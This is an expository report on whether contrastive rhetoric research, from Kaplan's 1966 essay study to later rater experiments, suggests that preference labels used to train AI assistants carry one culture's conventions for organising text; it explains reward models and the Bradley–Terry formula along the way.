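# Contrastive rhetoric and the cross-cultural validity of the preference labels behind AI assistants

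## What are contrastive rhetoric and preference labels, and why might they be connected?

Contrastive rhetoric is the study of how conventions for organising written text differ between languages and cultures. The American applied linguist Robert Kaplan started the field in 1966 with an article on foreign students' English essays, and some of its researchers now prefer the name intercultural rhetoric. A preference label is a record that someone, given two or more answers to the same question, preferred one to another. Companies that build AI assistants collect many of these labels and use them to train the assistants towards the kind of answer people chose.

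If readers judge a text partly by whether it follows the order they are used to, the people who supply preference labels may be rewarding their own community's writing habits, and the assistant may carry those habits to readers everywhere else. This sounds plausible, but it combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### One piece of advice in two orders

A rhetorical convention is what readers in a community expect of a text's organisation and manner: where the main point comes, how directly the writer puts it, how much digression is allowed. Suppose someone asks whether to sign a one-year or a two-year lease on a flat. One answer might run:

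> The one-year lease is the better choice. Rents nearby are rising, and the two-year lease would hold yours steady. But your job contract ends in ten months, and the two-year lease has no clause that lets you leave early.

Another might run:

> Rents nearby are rising, and the two-year lease would hold yours steady. But your job contract ends in ten months, and the two-year lease doesn't let you leave early, so I recommend the one-year lease.

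The two answers use identical sentences and differ only in where the recommendation appears. The conclusion-first answer opens with it, and the conclusion-last answer ends with it. A reader may be dissatisfied with either answer without having found a mistake in it. Someone used to conclusion-first writing may find the conclusion-last answer slow and wonder where it is heading. Someone with the opposite habit may find the conclusion-first answer abrupt, because it makes a recommendation before considering the tenant's circumstances.

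Readers also differ in how much work they expect a writer to do for them. Middlebury's *Global Styles of Rhetorical Organization*, a guide for student writers, suggests that prose which makes everything easy may show a lack of respect for the reader's intelligence. Kaplan (1966), in *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education*, argued that American instructors found foreign students' papers out of focus because the papers broke native readers' expectations about the sequence of thought. But he acknowledged that an English paragraph may state its point at the start or save it for the end, so it would be wrong to take the two lease answers as "the English order" and "the foreign order".

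### From a rater's choice to a score

An AI assistant begins as a base model, a language model that has learned to continue text but not yet to answer users. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one large base model continued with George W. Bush's name and then with text about internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. A model that had been trained further answered in two sentences and stopped.

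Developers turn a base model into an assistant in stages. They first train it on example questions with good answers, which teaches it the form of a reply. Then they collect preferences by having the model write two or more candidate responses to a prompt (the user's request) and asking a rater which is better. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, illustrates this step with a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One candidate explains that molecules in the air scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths, and the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Nearly any rater would make the same choice. The lease answers are harder to choose between because they differ only in order.

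Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number as the score for a response. In the last stage, the assistant responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. No rater needs to read these responses. When OpenAI published this method in 2022, for a model called InstructGPT, it used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the last stage. A fairly small set of human choices can therefore influence a lot of the assistant's later behaviour.

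The standard reward model rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which converts scores into the chance that a rater prefers one response to another:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two candidate responses, and r(x, y) is the score, or reward, that the reward model gives to response y for prompt x. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the conclusion-first lease answer scores 3 and the conclusion-last answer scores 2, the gap is 1 and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts a 73% chance that a rater picks the conclusion-first answer. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10 and 9 would also give 73%.

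Training uses the formula in reverse, estimating unknown scores from known choices. For each label, the algorithm computes a penalty, −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Reducing the total penalty raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and also raises the scores of other responses with the features that chosen responses tend to share.

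The formula has terms for the prompt and the responses, but none for the rater, so choices by readers in Ohio and Osaka enter the sum in the same way. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and the lack of a rater term is one place where the approximation could matter.

The labels also contain little information. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a response, on an eight-point scale in some early work by the AI company Anthropic, but Lambert's *Preference Data* explains that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice between responses before training. That choice shows only that the rater preferred one response to the alternatives offered. If both responses open with the conclusion, a rater who would have preferred it at the end cannot record that.

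Preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. AI models also supply some of the preference labels that people once supplied. The mix behind the latest assistants is not public. Still, Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, so it is a natural place to look for a rhetorical convention.

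### Does a label mean the same thing elsewhere?

Cross-cultural validity is the degree to which a label or score means the same thing, and predicts the same satisfaction, in different populations. For example, the reward gap of 1 might be exactly right for the population that supplied the labels, where 73 in 100 readers prefer the conclusion-first lease answer. In another country, perhaps only 40 in 100 do. The reward model's score would then predict its own raters' preferences accurately but the other country's poorly.

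Even in the original population, 27 readers in 100 disagreed. Tastes differ everywhere, so a few dissatisfied users abroad would not show that a score lacks validity. The test is whether the pattern of preference shifts from one population to the next.

It is harder to check whether questions and rating terms mean the same thing to different groups. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026), a paper on testing language models with literary interpretation, warns that translating a question or a rating term can change what it measures. It calls for evidence of comparability before anyone pools scores across languages. For example, if one group of raters takes "clear" to mean "I knew the answer at once" and another takes it to mean "I could follow every step", their ratings record different judgements, and an average of them measures neither.

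A population can also be a research community rather than a country. In *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) interviewed researchers who work across disciplines and listed structural, stylistic, rhetorical and citation norms that vary from one community to another. Two raters with the same nationality and first language may have learned to write in departments with quite different expectations. Sorting raters by nationality, as many studies do for convenience, can miss this difference.

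### Organisation, content and dialect

Cultural differences between texts include differences in organisation, content and dialect. A writer can change any one of these without changing the others, and Kaplan's argument concerns only organisation. Moving the recommendation from the start of the lease answer to the end changes its organisation. Telling the tenant to live with family until the job is settled changes its content, because that advice reflects a view about what families owe each other. Content also includes facts, such as what the local tenancy law allows. Writing "apartment" for "flat", or using the grammar of Indian or Nigerian English, changes the dialect.

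Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, a survey of culture in language technology, use slightly different categories, separating linguistic form and style from shared knowledge, the topics people care about, and values. They put both dialect and directness under form and style. Their example of directness is that a Polish speaker can phrase an offer of help as a command, which many English speakers would find rude. This report groups directness with organisation instead, because it concerns how a writer makes a point, not which variety of the language the writer uses.

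They also warn that these dimensions are hard to separate, as the lease example shows. A reader might dislike the opening "Take the one-year lease" because they think strangers should not give orders. That objection is about respect, which is a value, but it would reach the reward model as a preference for putting the conclusion last.

The distinction matters because much of the evidence on culture and AI concerns content. For instance, *CARE* (2025) is a set of human preference data built for cultural awareness, with Chinese, Arabic and Japanese questions about cultural entities, opinions, social norms and common sense. Training on such data might well teach a model more about Japanese manners, but it would not necessarily teach the model where a Japanese reader expects the main point.

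Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, make the same complaint about existing tests, which mostly check whether an answer contains the right cultural facts and ignore how it frames them. Their own audit collected about 1.1 million answers from three models to questions on Reddit forums tied to seven countries. Their measure closest to organisation is "manner", meaning whether a response is readable, brief and well structured. One of the three models judged every answer, including its own, with a yes or a no, and two human annotators agreed with its verdicts in 71% and 84% of the cases they checked. But a yes-or-no verdict on "well structured" assumes a settled standard of good structure, and Pawar and colleagues cite research showing that such standards depend on shared assumptions. The audit therefore cannot show whether readers in Korea and the United States want different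 structures.

An ordinary preference label records only which of two responses was preferred, though the two will usually differ in length, tone and facts as well as in the order of their points. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen point out that a preference for a whole essay gives a model little information about which part of the essay was at fault.

### The inference in five claims

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a rhetorical analysis of chatbots, raises a general version of the suspicion. It argues that annotators bring their own biases to their judgements, so a model's outputs may cater mainly to a minority's preferences. Researchers have also begun to apply contrastive rhetoric directly to language models. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) examined academic prose that a model wrote under British and Chinese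 personas. Although the model's internal states differed between the personas at selected points, the finished text did not confirm any of the contrastive-rhetoric hypotheses. This result is evidence about whether a model reproduces a national convention when given a persona, but it does not show whether raters have taught assistants a convention of their own.

To get from Kaplan's essays to a biased assistant, five things have to be true.

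1. Conventions differ between cultures. This fails if the differences Kaplan noticed came mainly from schooling, genre or an imperfect grasp of English.

2. Readers' judgements follow their own convention. People may write in one order and be quite content to read another. Raters may also favour an early conclusion for reasons that have nothing to do with culture: Lambert lists, among the known biases in preference data, a tendency for the beginning of a response to sway the choice more than it should.

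3. The labels come from a narrow range of readers. A varied pool of raters would weaken this claim, and so would instructions strict enough to override the raters' own habits.

4. The reward model learns the convention. It can do so only if candidate responses differ in organisation often enough, and if differences in length or accuracy do not drown the signal.

5. Users elsewhere are worse served as a result. Readers who enjoy a slow approach in an essay may want the answer at the top when they ask a machine about a lease.

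The causal link in the last claim, "as a result", needs separate evidence. An assistant could have learned to put conclusions first from the text its base model was trained on, or from the example answers in the first stage of training, before any rater had compared two responses. It might then serve users abroad badly for reasons unrelated to its preference labels, and recruiting a wider range of raters would not remove the cause.

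## What did Kaplan find, and how much of it has survived?

The idea that writing conventions differ between cultures began as an answer to a teaching problem. In the early 1960s, American colleges had foreign students who had mastered English grammar but still could not write an acceptable term paper or thesis. Their instructors wrote comments such as "Lacks organization" and "Lacks cohesion". Kaplan, who taught at the University of Southern California, thought these comments were essentially accurate. He tried to explain the problems by comparing how students from different language backgrounds built their paragraphs, in volume 16 of *Language Learning*.

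### Six hundred essays and five drawings

From autumn 1963 to autumn 1965 Kaplan collected about 700 compositions that foreign students had written in English. He discarded 99 because their writers came from language groups too small to analyse, including 46 papers by Persian speakers, one by a Finn and one by a Russian. He sorted the other 598 into three groups: 129 by speakers of Semitic languages, nearly all Arabic; 381 by speakers of East and South-East Asian languages; and 88 by speakers of Romance languages, most of them from Latin America. He summarised his analysis in five small drawings, now the best-known part of the article.

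| Kaplan's label | Drawing | How a paragraph develops | Examples he printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | A straight line | It states a topic and supports it without leaving it | A passage from Macaulay's history of England |
| Semitic | Parallel lines joined in a zigzag | It builds up pairs of balanced statements | Bible verses; two essays by Arabic speakers |
| Oriental | A spiral | It circles the subject without looking at it directly | One essay by a Korean speaker |
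| Romance | A line with sharp detours | It digresses and comes back | A translated passage of French philosophy; one essay each by a French and a Spanish speaker |
| Russian | A similar crooked line, partly dotted | It adds long parentheses, many of them irrelevant to the main idea | One translated passage of political journalism |

Kaplan's most detailed case is Arabic. He started from the balanced clauses of the Old Testament, which pair a line about the righteous with a matching line about the wicked, and looked for the same habit in students' prose. In one student's 210-word story about studying hard to win a cousin's bicycle, he counted thirteen coordinating words such as "and", "but" or "so", and seven of the eleven sentences began with one. He noted that English readers often judge maturity of style by subordination, where words like "because" and "although" make one clause depend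 on another, so they find this kind of writing awkward.

Kaplan had less evidence for the spiral. A Korean student asked to define college education began by defining a college, then wrote about how hellish life would be without education, then about human progress and civilisation, and ended by saying the subject was too important to need mentioning. Kaplan complained that the paper "arrives where it should have started". For the Romance pattern, he used a passage in which the philosopher Henri Bergson argues that people laugh only at what is human and wonders in passing why other philosophers have paid so little attention to this. Kaplan found the aside interesting but structurally unnecessary, and thought French and Spanish allowed much more digression than English.

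### What the essays could not show

Kaplan printed five student essays but did not report how many of the 598 essays followed the pattern he assigned to their group, so the spiral might describe most of the Korean essays or only a few striking ones.

His labels also cover less than they seem to. A footnote limits "Oriental" to Chinese and Korean and excludes Japanese. Yet Japanese speakers wrote 135 of the papers, more than speakers of any other language. Chinese and Korean speakers wrote only 167 of the 381 papers in the Asian group, so the spiral does not apply to more than half of them. Later writers lost sight of this limit. Mok (1993), in *Contrastive Rhetoric and the Japanese Writer of EFL*, cites Kaplan for a circular style in Japanese, while adding that the matter is controversial. The Russian drawing has the least support. Kaplan had discarded his only essay by a Russian student,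 so he relied on a single translated paragraph about Khrushchev's fall from power, and he admitted that some of its difficulty came from Russian sentence structure.

The design has a more basic gap, because Kaplan collected nothing his students had written in their first languages. Although he warned teachers against assuming that a student who writes well in one language will write well in another, he could not tell whether the Korean student would have organised a Korean essay the same way, or whether a Korean teacher would have liked it. He did consider whether this student was simply bad at defining abstract things, and replied that the student was majoring in mathematics, which is a weak answer because many good mathematicians write poor essays.

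Kaplan also had no sample of ordinary American writing. He compared students' class exercises, written in a foreign language, with the prose of Macaulay, a celebrated Victorian historian. American first-year essays might have contained detours and long chains of "and" too. Limited English could also produce some of these features, because a writer who knows few connecting words will lean on "and" and "but". The bicycle essay is a story, in which events naturally follow one another, so it is an odd text to measure against a model of expository prose.

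The evidence that the essays were badly ordered came from American instructors' comments, and Kaplan, who also analyzed the essays, came from the same tradition. The 1966 study is therefore closer to a set of ratings than to a survey of the world's prose. Mok describes a 1982 study in which Cheng looked at samples by native English speakers and saw concentric circles around a base theme rather than Kaplan's straight line. Connor (2002), in *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric*, suggests that the straight line may show what English speakers regard as coherent, whether or not they write that way.

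Kaplan's study reflects instructors' reactions to essays, which makes it more relevant to preference labels in one way, because a label also records a reader's reaction. But the essays were full of grammatical errors, and Kaplan had no way to separate the instructors' reactions to the order of ideas from their reactions to the quality of the English. Separating them requires controlled experiments with raters.

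Kaplan was more careful than the drawings suggest. He wrote that his categories were not mutually exclusive, and that Ezra Pound wrote circular paragraphs and William Faulkner wildly digressive ones. He also wrote that nobody could build a meaningful system without much more accurate descriptions, and said he meant no criticism of other ways of writing. Yet he concluded that "each language and each culture has a paragraph order unique to itself", which is hard to reconcile with those caveats. If English and other languages all allow the main point at either end of a paragraph, they can differ at most in how often writers choose each order.

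By 1987, Mok reports, Kaplan had revised his view and held that every written language allows all the rhetorical modes but prefers some of them. In a book he edited with Connor that year, he called his early view a "notion". He also acknowledged that researchers in 1966 had few methods for analysing whole texts. The revised claim is more plausible, but it is about how often each language uses each mode, and the 1966 article gives no such frequencies for any language's own prose.

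The phrase "thought patterns" in Kaplan's title led to a separate dispute over whether he was invoking the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that the language people speak shapes how they think and, in its strong form, determines it. Ying argued in 2000 that Kaplan had never meant this and had claimed only that rhetoric grows out of a culture. Matsuda replied the next year with a message from Kaplan confirming that the hypothesis had influenced him a great deal. The inference about AI raters doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

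### Who connects the ideas, the writer or the reader?

In the 1980s, the linguist John Hinds compared how writers and readers of Japanese and English share the work of connecting a text's ideas. He called English writer-responsible because its readers expect the writer to explain the connections, and Japanese reader-responsible because the writer gives hints and readers enjoy working out the rest. On this view, two texts could follow the same order and still suit different readers. For example, an answer to the tenant choosing a lease might contain only two facts: the job contract ends in ten months, and the two-year lease has no early exit. A reader used to hints would understand this as a recommendation against the two-year lease, while another reader would wonder why the answer had no conclusion.

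Hinds also drew attention to a four-part pattern from classical Chinese poetry, called *ki-shō-ten-ketsu* in Japanese and *qi-cheng-zhuan-he* in Chinese. The parts are an opening, a development, a turn and a conclusion. The pattern can be short. In a well-known poem by Li Bai, the speaker sees moonlight by the bed, takes it for frost, looks up at the moon, then looks down and thinks of home. English readers supposedly find the turn disorienting.

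Accounts of the turn differ. Mok describes it as an abrupt transition or a vaguely related point. *Kishoutenketsu and the 5-Paragraph Essay* puts the thesis in the turn. Cahill, in a 2003 article on Chinese and Japanese scholarship, argued that the turn develops an essay by other means and is neither circular nor a digression. The conclusion-last lease answer, which few English readers would find foreign, comes close to Cahill's version. It opens with rising rents, develops the point with the fixed rent of the two-year lease, turns to the job contract and ends with the recommendation.

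Hinds claimed more broadly that Japanese, Chinese, Korean and Thai writers tend to delay stating their purpose. Much of his Japanese evidence came from popular essays, but he compared it with a different genre, the tightly organised paragraph taught in English-speaking schools. In either language, a writer may take longer to reach the point in a newspaper column than in an instruction manual. Mok adds that Japanese pupils still encounter the four-part pattern in school but that writers rarely use it in modern prose, though it may still influence what Japanese readers consider good writing.

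That last possibility matters for raters, who read far more than they write, but it is a conjecture. Salski and Dolgikh (2018), in *Reader Versus Writer Responsibility Revisited*, point out that researchers since Hinds have done little to establish what makes a language or text reader-responsible or writer-responsible. Meanwhile, textbooks present the distinction as settled. Howard Community College's *Whose Job Is It to Make “Good” Writing?* tells students that Chinese or Japanese readers of a paper on climate change might feel a bit insulted if the writer explained what climate change is.

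### Culture or schooling?

In 1972 Kaplan traced his Chinese pattern to the eight-legged essay, a classical form with strict rules about parallel parts, and suggested that educated Chinese writers might fall into it instinctively when they wrote English. Liu (2005), in *Rhetorical education through writing instruction across cultures*, recounts how Kaplan fitted four students' English essays into the eight parts. Four essays are a very small sample, and fitting them to the form afterwards does not show that the students had it in mind. The linguist Andy Kirkpatrick later read the advice in five Chinese textbooks published between 1964 and 1990. He found it closer to contemporary Anglo-American style than to traditional Chinese style, and thought the eight-legged essay unlikely to influence present-day writers in mainland China.

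Mohan and Lo (1985), in *Academic Writing and Chinese Students*, explained the students' difficulties differently. They argued that Chinese expository prose was not organised so differently from English, and that the students were still developing as writers after English lessons that had concentrated on correct sentences. Mok's description of Japanese high schools fits this explanation well. English composition there consisted largely of translating, combining sentences and memorising, and pupils seldom wrote anything longer than a paragraph. A student with that training might write a disorganised English essay without carrying over any Japanese pattern.

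Defenders of cultural transfer could point to professional journalists, whose writing can hardly be explained by inexperience. In 1985 Matalene found the same sequence in her Chinese students' persuasive essays and in articles from the English-language newspaper *China Daily*: an incident, the unhappy history of the problem, the much improved situation today and a moral exhortation. But *China Daily* is a state newspaper, and a story of past misfortune and present improvement may be a political genre more than a national habit of mind. Liu also objects that the results of this research cannot be combined, because some researchers studied English essays, others translations from Chinese and others a single newspaper article.

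A better test asks the same people to write in both their first and second languages. Hirose (2003) did this in *Comparing L1 and L2 organizational patterns in the argumentative writing of Japanese EFL students* and found that a majority put the main point first, which researchers call a deductive pattern, in both Japanese and English. The students' organisation scores in the two languages were not significantly correlated. This counts against the idea that each writer carries one way of organising from the first language to the second.

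Kobayashi and Rinnert, in *Task Response and Text Construction across L1 and L2 Writing*, looked more closely at the effect of training. Their 28 first-year university students in Japan had similar, intermediate English. Before university, some had received intensive coaching in Japanese essays, some in English essays, some in both and some in neither. Each student wrote one essay in each language on an open question, such as what they thought about living at home or alone. In Japanese, 10 essays were purely expository, for instance weighing each choice's advantages without taking a side, and 5 were purely argumentative. In English, 3 were purely expository and 13 were purely argumentative. The other essays mixed the two forms or were personal reflections. Of the seven students coached only in English essays, none wrote a purely argumentative essay in Japanese, but five did in English.

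Once the students decided to argue, however, they stated their position at the beginning and the end in both languages. The language affected whether they thought the question called for a recommendation, but had little effect on where they put it. A rater with similar habits might dislike any advice about which lease to sign, even if it came in the last sentence. This is a small study, and coaching for university entrance exams is an unusual kind of training.

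Other evidence suggests that people can learn these patterns quickly. Kobayashi and Rinnert cite a study by Berman, who gave Icelandic secondary pupils 14 lessons in persuasive writing in either Icelandic or English. The effects were equally marked in both languages. Japanese teaching may also have changed. In 1984 Kobayashi found that Japanese people writing in Japanese tended to move from the specific to the general, while Americans did the reverse. By the early 2000s, analyses of Japanese exam coaching and junior high school textbooks found that both taught pupils to state their opinion first. These studies looked at different kinds of texts, so they do not prove that a national habit reversed in twenty years, but Kaplan himself had said that rhetoric varies within a culture over time.

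A writing convention could lead a rater to prefer one answer over another whether it comes from classical poetry or last year's textbook. But its origin affects who shares it. If schools teach conventions, a 50-year-old and a 20-year-old from the same city may have learned different ones, and someone who took an English writing course in Seoul may expect much the same as someone who took one in Chicago.

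### The charge of stereotyping

In the 1990s critics attacked the field's basic categories as well as its evidence. Zamel objected in 1997 that contrastive rhetoric treated cultures as "discrete, discontinuous, and predictable", and Spack worried about labelling students by their first language. Ryuko Kubota argued that a simple division between East and West promoted the idea that Western writing is superior. In 2004 she and Al Lehner proposed a "critical contrastive rhetoric", which starts from the variation within each group and examines how power affects which way of writing counts as standard.

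Connor replied that the critics were largely attacking an old version of the field. Its researchers now explained differences by schooling, discipline, genre and mismatched expectations as well as by national culture. She also drew on the linguist Deborah Tannen's argument that research on cultural differences can reinforce stereotypes, but that ignoring the differences leads people to misread one another, which also causes discrimination. Ilona Leki, a specialist in second-language writing whose 1991 review Mok summarises, valued the research mainly for what it could tell students. Students who learn that American readers expect something different have less reason to think their own writing is defective.

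The critics were right about some of the early work. Connor acknowledged that the field had often sorted students into separate cultural groups, and in 1996 she had defined culture as the patterns and rules that a community shares. The name intercultural rhetoric marks the change of approach. *Contrastive Rhetoric: Reaching to intercultural rhetoric* (Connor, Nagelhout and Rozycki, 2008) collects studies of grant proposals, business letters, editorials and book reviews as well as school essays. English was a second language for 13 of its 17 contributors.

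The differences could be real despite the argument about stereotypes, since two groups of writers can each vary widely and still have different averages.

### Which differences recur?

To find out what is conventional in a language, researchers have to look at what people write in it, preferably for readers in their own country. Bradley's *The Value of Contrastive Rhetoric in the Japanese EFL Classroom* describes how many researchers did this from the 1980s on, often using professional and published texts instead of student exercises. One large project compared high school students' writing in their mother tongues in 14 countries.

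The most consistent result Connor reports is that Finnish academics put their main point later than native English speakers did and wrote less "text about text", such as "this section argues that". She and her colleagues found the same difficulties in Finnish scientists' grant proposals, and research on business writing suggested the same. The two lease answers differ in the same way, and here the difference appears across several genres in the work of competent professionals. Kaplan's drawings miss it because he had discarded his only Finnish essay. Comparisons of Polish and English psychology articles found the English ones more direct and assertive, and *The Transfer of L1 Rhetoric in L2 Texts* describes research by Clyne on German academics who carried German conventions into their English. A simple contrast between Western and Eastern rhetoric can't account for these differences within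 Europe.

Chinese has attracted more research, with less consistent results:

- Scollon and Scollon compared how 14 newspapers in Hong Kong and mainland China reported the same story, some in English and most in Chinese. They found the four-part pattern, conclusion-first reports and conclusion-last reports in both languages.
- Zhu found that 20 sales letters from mainland China developed in a straight line.
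- Kong found that Chinese business letters in Hong Kong delayed their requests and justified them first, while letters by native English writers were more direct. He attributed this to what the correspondents expected of their relationship, and not to the structure of either language.
- Taylor and Chen studied introductions to scientific papers and found one underlying structure in both languages. Chinese scientists tended to leave out the summary of earlier research, whether they were writing in Chinese or English.

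Genre seems to matter at least as much as language here. If Kong is right about the request letters, the delay is a way of being polite to someone the writer needs something from. When an assistant answers a question, the reader is the one who needs something, so the finding gives little guidance about where a Chinese reader would want the answer.

Student essays, which Kaplan began with, now depart furthest from his account. Lei found that most of 69 English essays put the point first (*Discourse Features of Argumentative Essays Written by Chinese EFL Students*). Fang, Yu and Cheng (2020) found that 92% of the students in a sample of 88 essays did so (*Features of Rhetorical Organization in L2 Argumentative Essays by Chinese EFL Students*). A small study by Xu (2015) partly conflicts with these results. It found no traditional Chinese pattern among 16 first-year students, but their thesis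 statements seemed to come late (*Indirectness in Chinese Students' Academic Essays*). All these essays were in English, so the results may show only that English teaching works.

*A multidimensional comparison of discourse organization in English and Chinese university students' argumentative writing* (Liu and Furneaux, 2013) avoided that problem by including essays in Chinese. Liu and Furneaux recorded whether each essay had a thesis statement and topic sentences, and where these appeared. The Chinese students tended to be direct in both languages, while the native English writers were typically indirect, which is the reverse of what Kaplan's drawings would predict.

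A less obvious difference is in what an argument has to include. Liu compared three American and three Chinese websites that teach argumentative writing. Both groups recommended an introduction, a body and a conclusion, but the American sites said writers must anticipate opposing views, while the Chinese sites put more emphasis on analogies. Connor reports a similar claim by Hatim, that Arabic writers more often state a thesis and support it, while Western writers more often set out an opposing view and rebut it. Six websites and one scholar's generalisation are modest evidence, but if the contrast holds, a rater could find an answer incomplete because it lacks an objection or an analogy, even when its conclusion is in the expected place.

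The size of these differences is harder to establish because researchers often report only which group was more direct, not by how much. Computational work can measure small differences across many languages, but so far it has measured other features of writing. *Learning to Write Rationally* (2024) compared English essays by speakers of 11 first languages while controlling for proficiency. One of its measures was entropy, roughly how unpredictable the wording is. In one set of comparisons, the average for Japanese speakers was 0.42 lower than for Hindi speakers, while German and Spanish speakers differed by only 0.002. A first language can evidently leave traces in someone's English, but predictable wording has no necessary connection with where the writer puts the main point.

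The differences may also be shrinking. Upton and Connor examined job application letters from Finland, Belgium and the United States over ten years and found that the later letters were more alike than the earlier ones. When Connor and her colleagues trained Finnish scientists to apply for European Union grants, they at first taught a style based on Anglo-American writing. They then realised that the people scoring the proposals in Brussels were scientists from every member state, with many different first languages. These raters might no longer be applying a native English standard, and Connor suggested that a shared "Eurorhetoric" might have emerged among them.

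## Do readers from different cultures rate the same essay differently?

Finnish scientists who put their main point late may still enjoy papers that put it first. To find out whether readers rate a text higher when it follows their own convention, researchers need to give readers from different backgrounds the same text in two arrangements and compare the scores. The closest experiments come from language testing, where the question matters because a candidate's mark should not depend on who reads the essay.

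### Two essays in sixteen versions

In the best-known experiment, published in 1996, Hiroe Kobayashi and Carol Rinnert arranged the same essay content in an American and a Japanese pattern and asked four groups of readers to score the results. According to Wang's summary in *Cultural Experience as Rater-Text Interaction* (2010), Japanese students without training in English writing rated the Japanese pattern higher, while native English-speaking teachers preferred the American one. Experienced Japanese teachers of English did not differ significantly from the native speakers.

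Kobayashi describes the materials in more detail in *The Relative Influence of Language Use Errors and Coherence Breaks*, which uses data the pair first presented in 1993. The 1996 article, which has the same four groups, apparently uses the same data. The 465 readers were 127 students with no English writing instruction at university, 128 students with at least a semester of it, 104 Japanese teachers of English and 106 native English-speaking teachers, most of them from the United States and Canada. Nearly all the teachers worked at colleges and universities in Japan.

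The researchers started from two student essays, one on what television does to family life and one comparing cars with bicycles. They produced sixteen versions by writing each essay in both patterns and each pattern in four conditions: free of errors, with 25 typical language errors, with sentences out of order inside the paragraphs, and with both faults. Each reader scored one essay on each topic, using 10-point scales for content, clarity and five other qualities.

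*Culturally Influenced Communication Patterns* (Rinnert, 1995) describes the American pattern as stating a thesis in the introduction, supporting it and restating it at the end. The Japanese pattern instead introduces the topic without taking a view, moves from specific points to a general one and leaves more for the reader to work out.

Rinnert reports a split between students and native teachers over the television essay, whose American and Japanese versions had the same content. Some of the untrained students complained that the American version made its main point twice and was too one-sided. The native teachers, along with many of the Japanese teachers and trained students, complained that the Japanese version had no thesis in its introduction and took no stand in its conclusion. Contrastive rhetoric predicts both sets of complaints.

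The car essay fits less well. In a note, Kobayashi mentions that the native teachers rated its Japanese version higher than its American one, and suggests that they were responding to connecting words and vivid vocabulary. If so, the two versions differed in more than their pattern. A balanced treatment may also suit a comparison of two vehicles better than it suits an attack on television.

Kobayashi also left rhetorical pattern out of the later analysis, mainly because it had not been a significant factor in the earlier one. That result is compatible with the split between groups, since opposite preferences would cancel out in an average over all readers. But the evidence for a cultural preference is then a comparison between groups on one topic, and the summaries by Wang and Rinnert give the direction of the preference but not its size.

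Language errors lowered the average clarity score from 8.06 to 6.89, while putting sentences out of order lowered it to 7.37. The errors also lowered the content scores, from 7.59 to 6.09 among the Japanese teachers and from 7.19 to 6.28 among the native speakers, even though the content was supposed to be the same in every version.

The result is also hard to apply to the order of ideas. The Japanese version of the car essay ends by saying that nobody can choose which vehicle is better, because it depends on each person's lifestyle and needs. It makes no recommendation, whereas a conclusion-last answer would make one at the end. Since the readers complained largely about one-sidedness, repetition and failure to take a stand, the experiment is better evidence that readers disagree about whether a text should argue for something than that they disagree about where the conclusion should go.

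### Learning to read like a native teacher

The most useful result for anyone choosing raters is that the Japanese teachers resembled the native teachers more than they resembled untrained Japanese students. *Differing Perceptions of EFL Writing among Readers in Japan* (Rinnert and Kobayashi, 2001) examined this more closely through readers' criteria and comments. Untrained students attended mostly to content. Trained students and Japanese teachers cared more about clarity, logical connections and organisation, and so came closer to the native speakers. Rinnert and Kobayashi inferred that Japanese readers gradually move from preferring features of Japanese writing to preferring many features of English writing.

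This is a plausible account, but the 2001 article also had 465 readers in four groups, so it is probably a second analysis of the same people and not an independent confirmation. It also compares different people at one time, and nobody followed students through an English writing course to see whether their preferences changed. People who already liked direct writing may have been more likely to become English teachers.

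Reading ability could also explain part of the difference. The untrained students did not significantly distinguish error-free essays from those with errors or disordered sentences, and Kobayashi thought this was partly because they didn't know English well enough to notice the problems. A reader who struggles with the sentences may concentrate on content because it is easiest to judge.

Even so, nationality would have been a poor predictor of how these Japanese readers scored an essay. If a company recruited raters in Japan and selected them for excellent English, it might get people whose expectations were already close to those of an American composition teacher, and their labels would then be less diverse than the raters' nationalities suggested.

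Exposure to other conventions might also make native English speakers more tolerant of them. Shi, Wang and Wen, in *Teaching Experience and Evaluation of Second-Language Students’ Writing*, cite a 1989 finding by Hamp-Lyons that experience with a writer's language and culture could bias native readers for or against the writing. Wang tested a version of this idea with American teachers, ten who had taught in China for at least a year and eight who had never been there. The two groups' average scores for Chinese students' essays differed by 0.03 on a five-point scale, which was far from significant. One of the teachers who had worked in China reported deliberately marking more strictly to compensate for understanding the writers too easily. Most of that group had spent only a year or two there, so the comparison may be weak evidence about people who have lived with both traditions for a decade.

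### The same score for different reasons

Other studies have found little or no difference in scores. In 2001 Ling Shi compared 23 native English-speaking teachers with 23 Chinese teachers, all working in China, who marked the same ten essays by Chinese university students. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, but according to Wang's summary, the native speakers made more positive comments about content and language, while the Chinese teachers made more negative ones about organisation and length.

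Shi and colleagues studied what appear to be the same teachers and essays, but compared scores by how long each teacher had taught English writing. The teachers used a 10-point scale with no criteria, so they had to rely on their own sense of good writing. Those with at least five years' experience gave an average score of 6.05, compared with 7.26 from those with none. The differences were significant for four of the ten essays.

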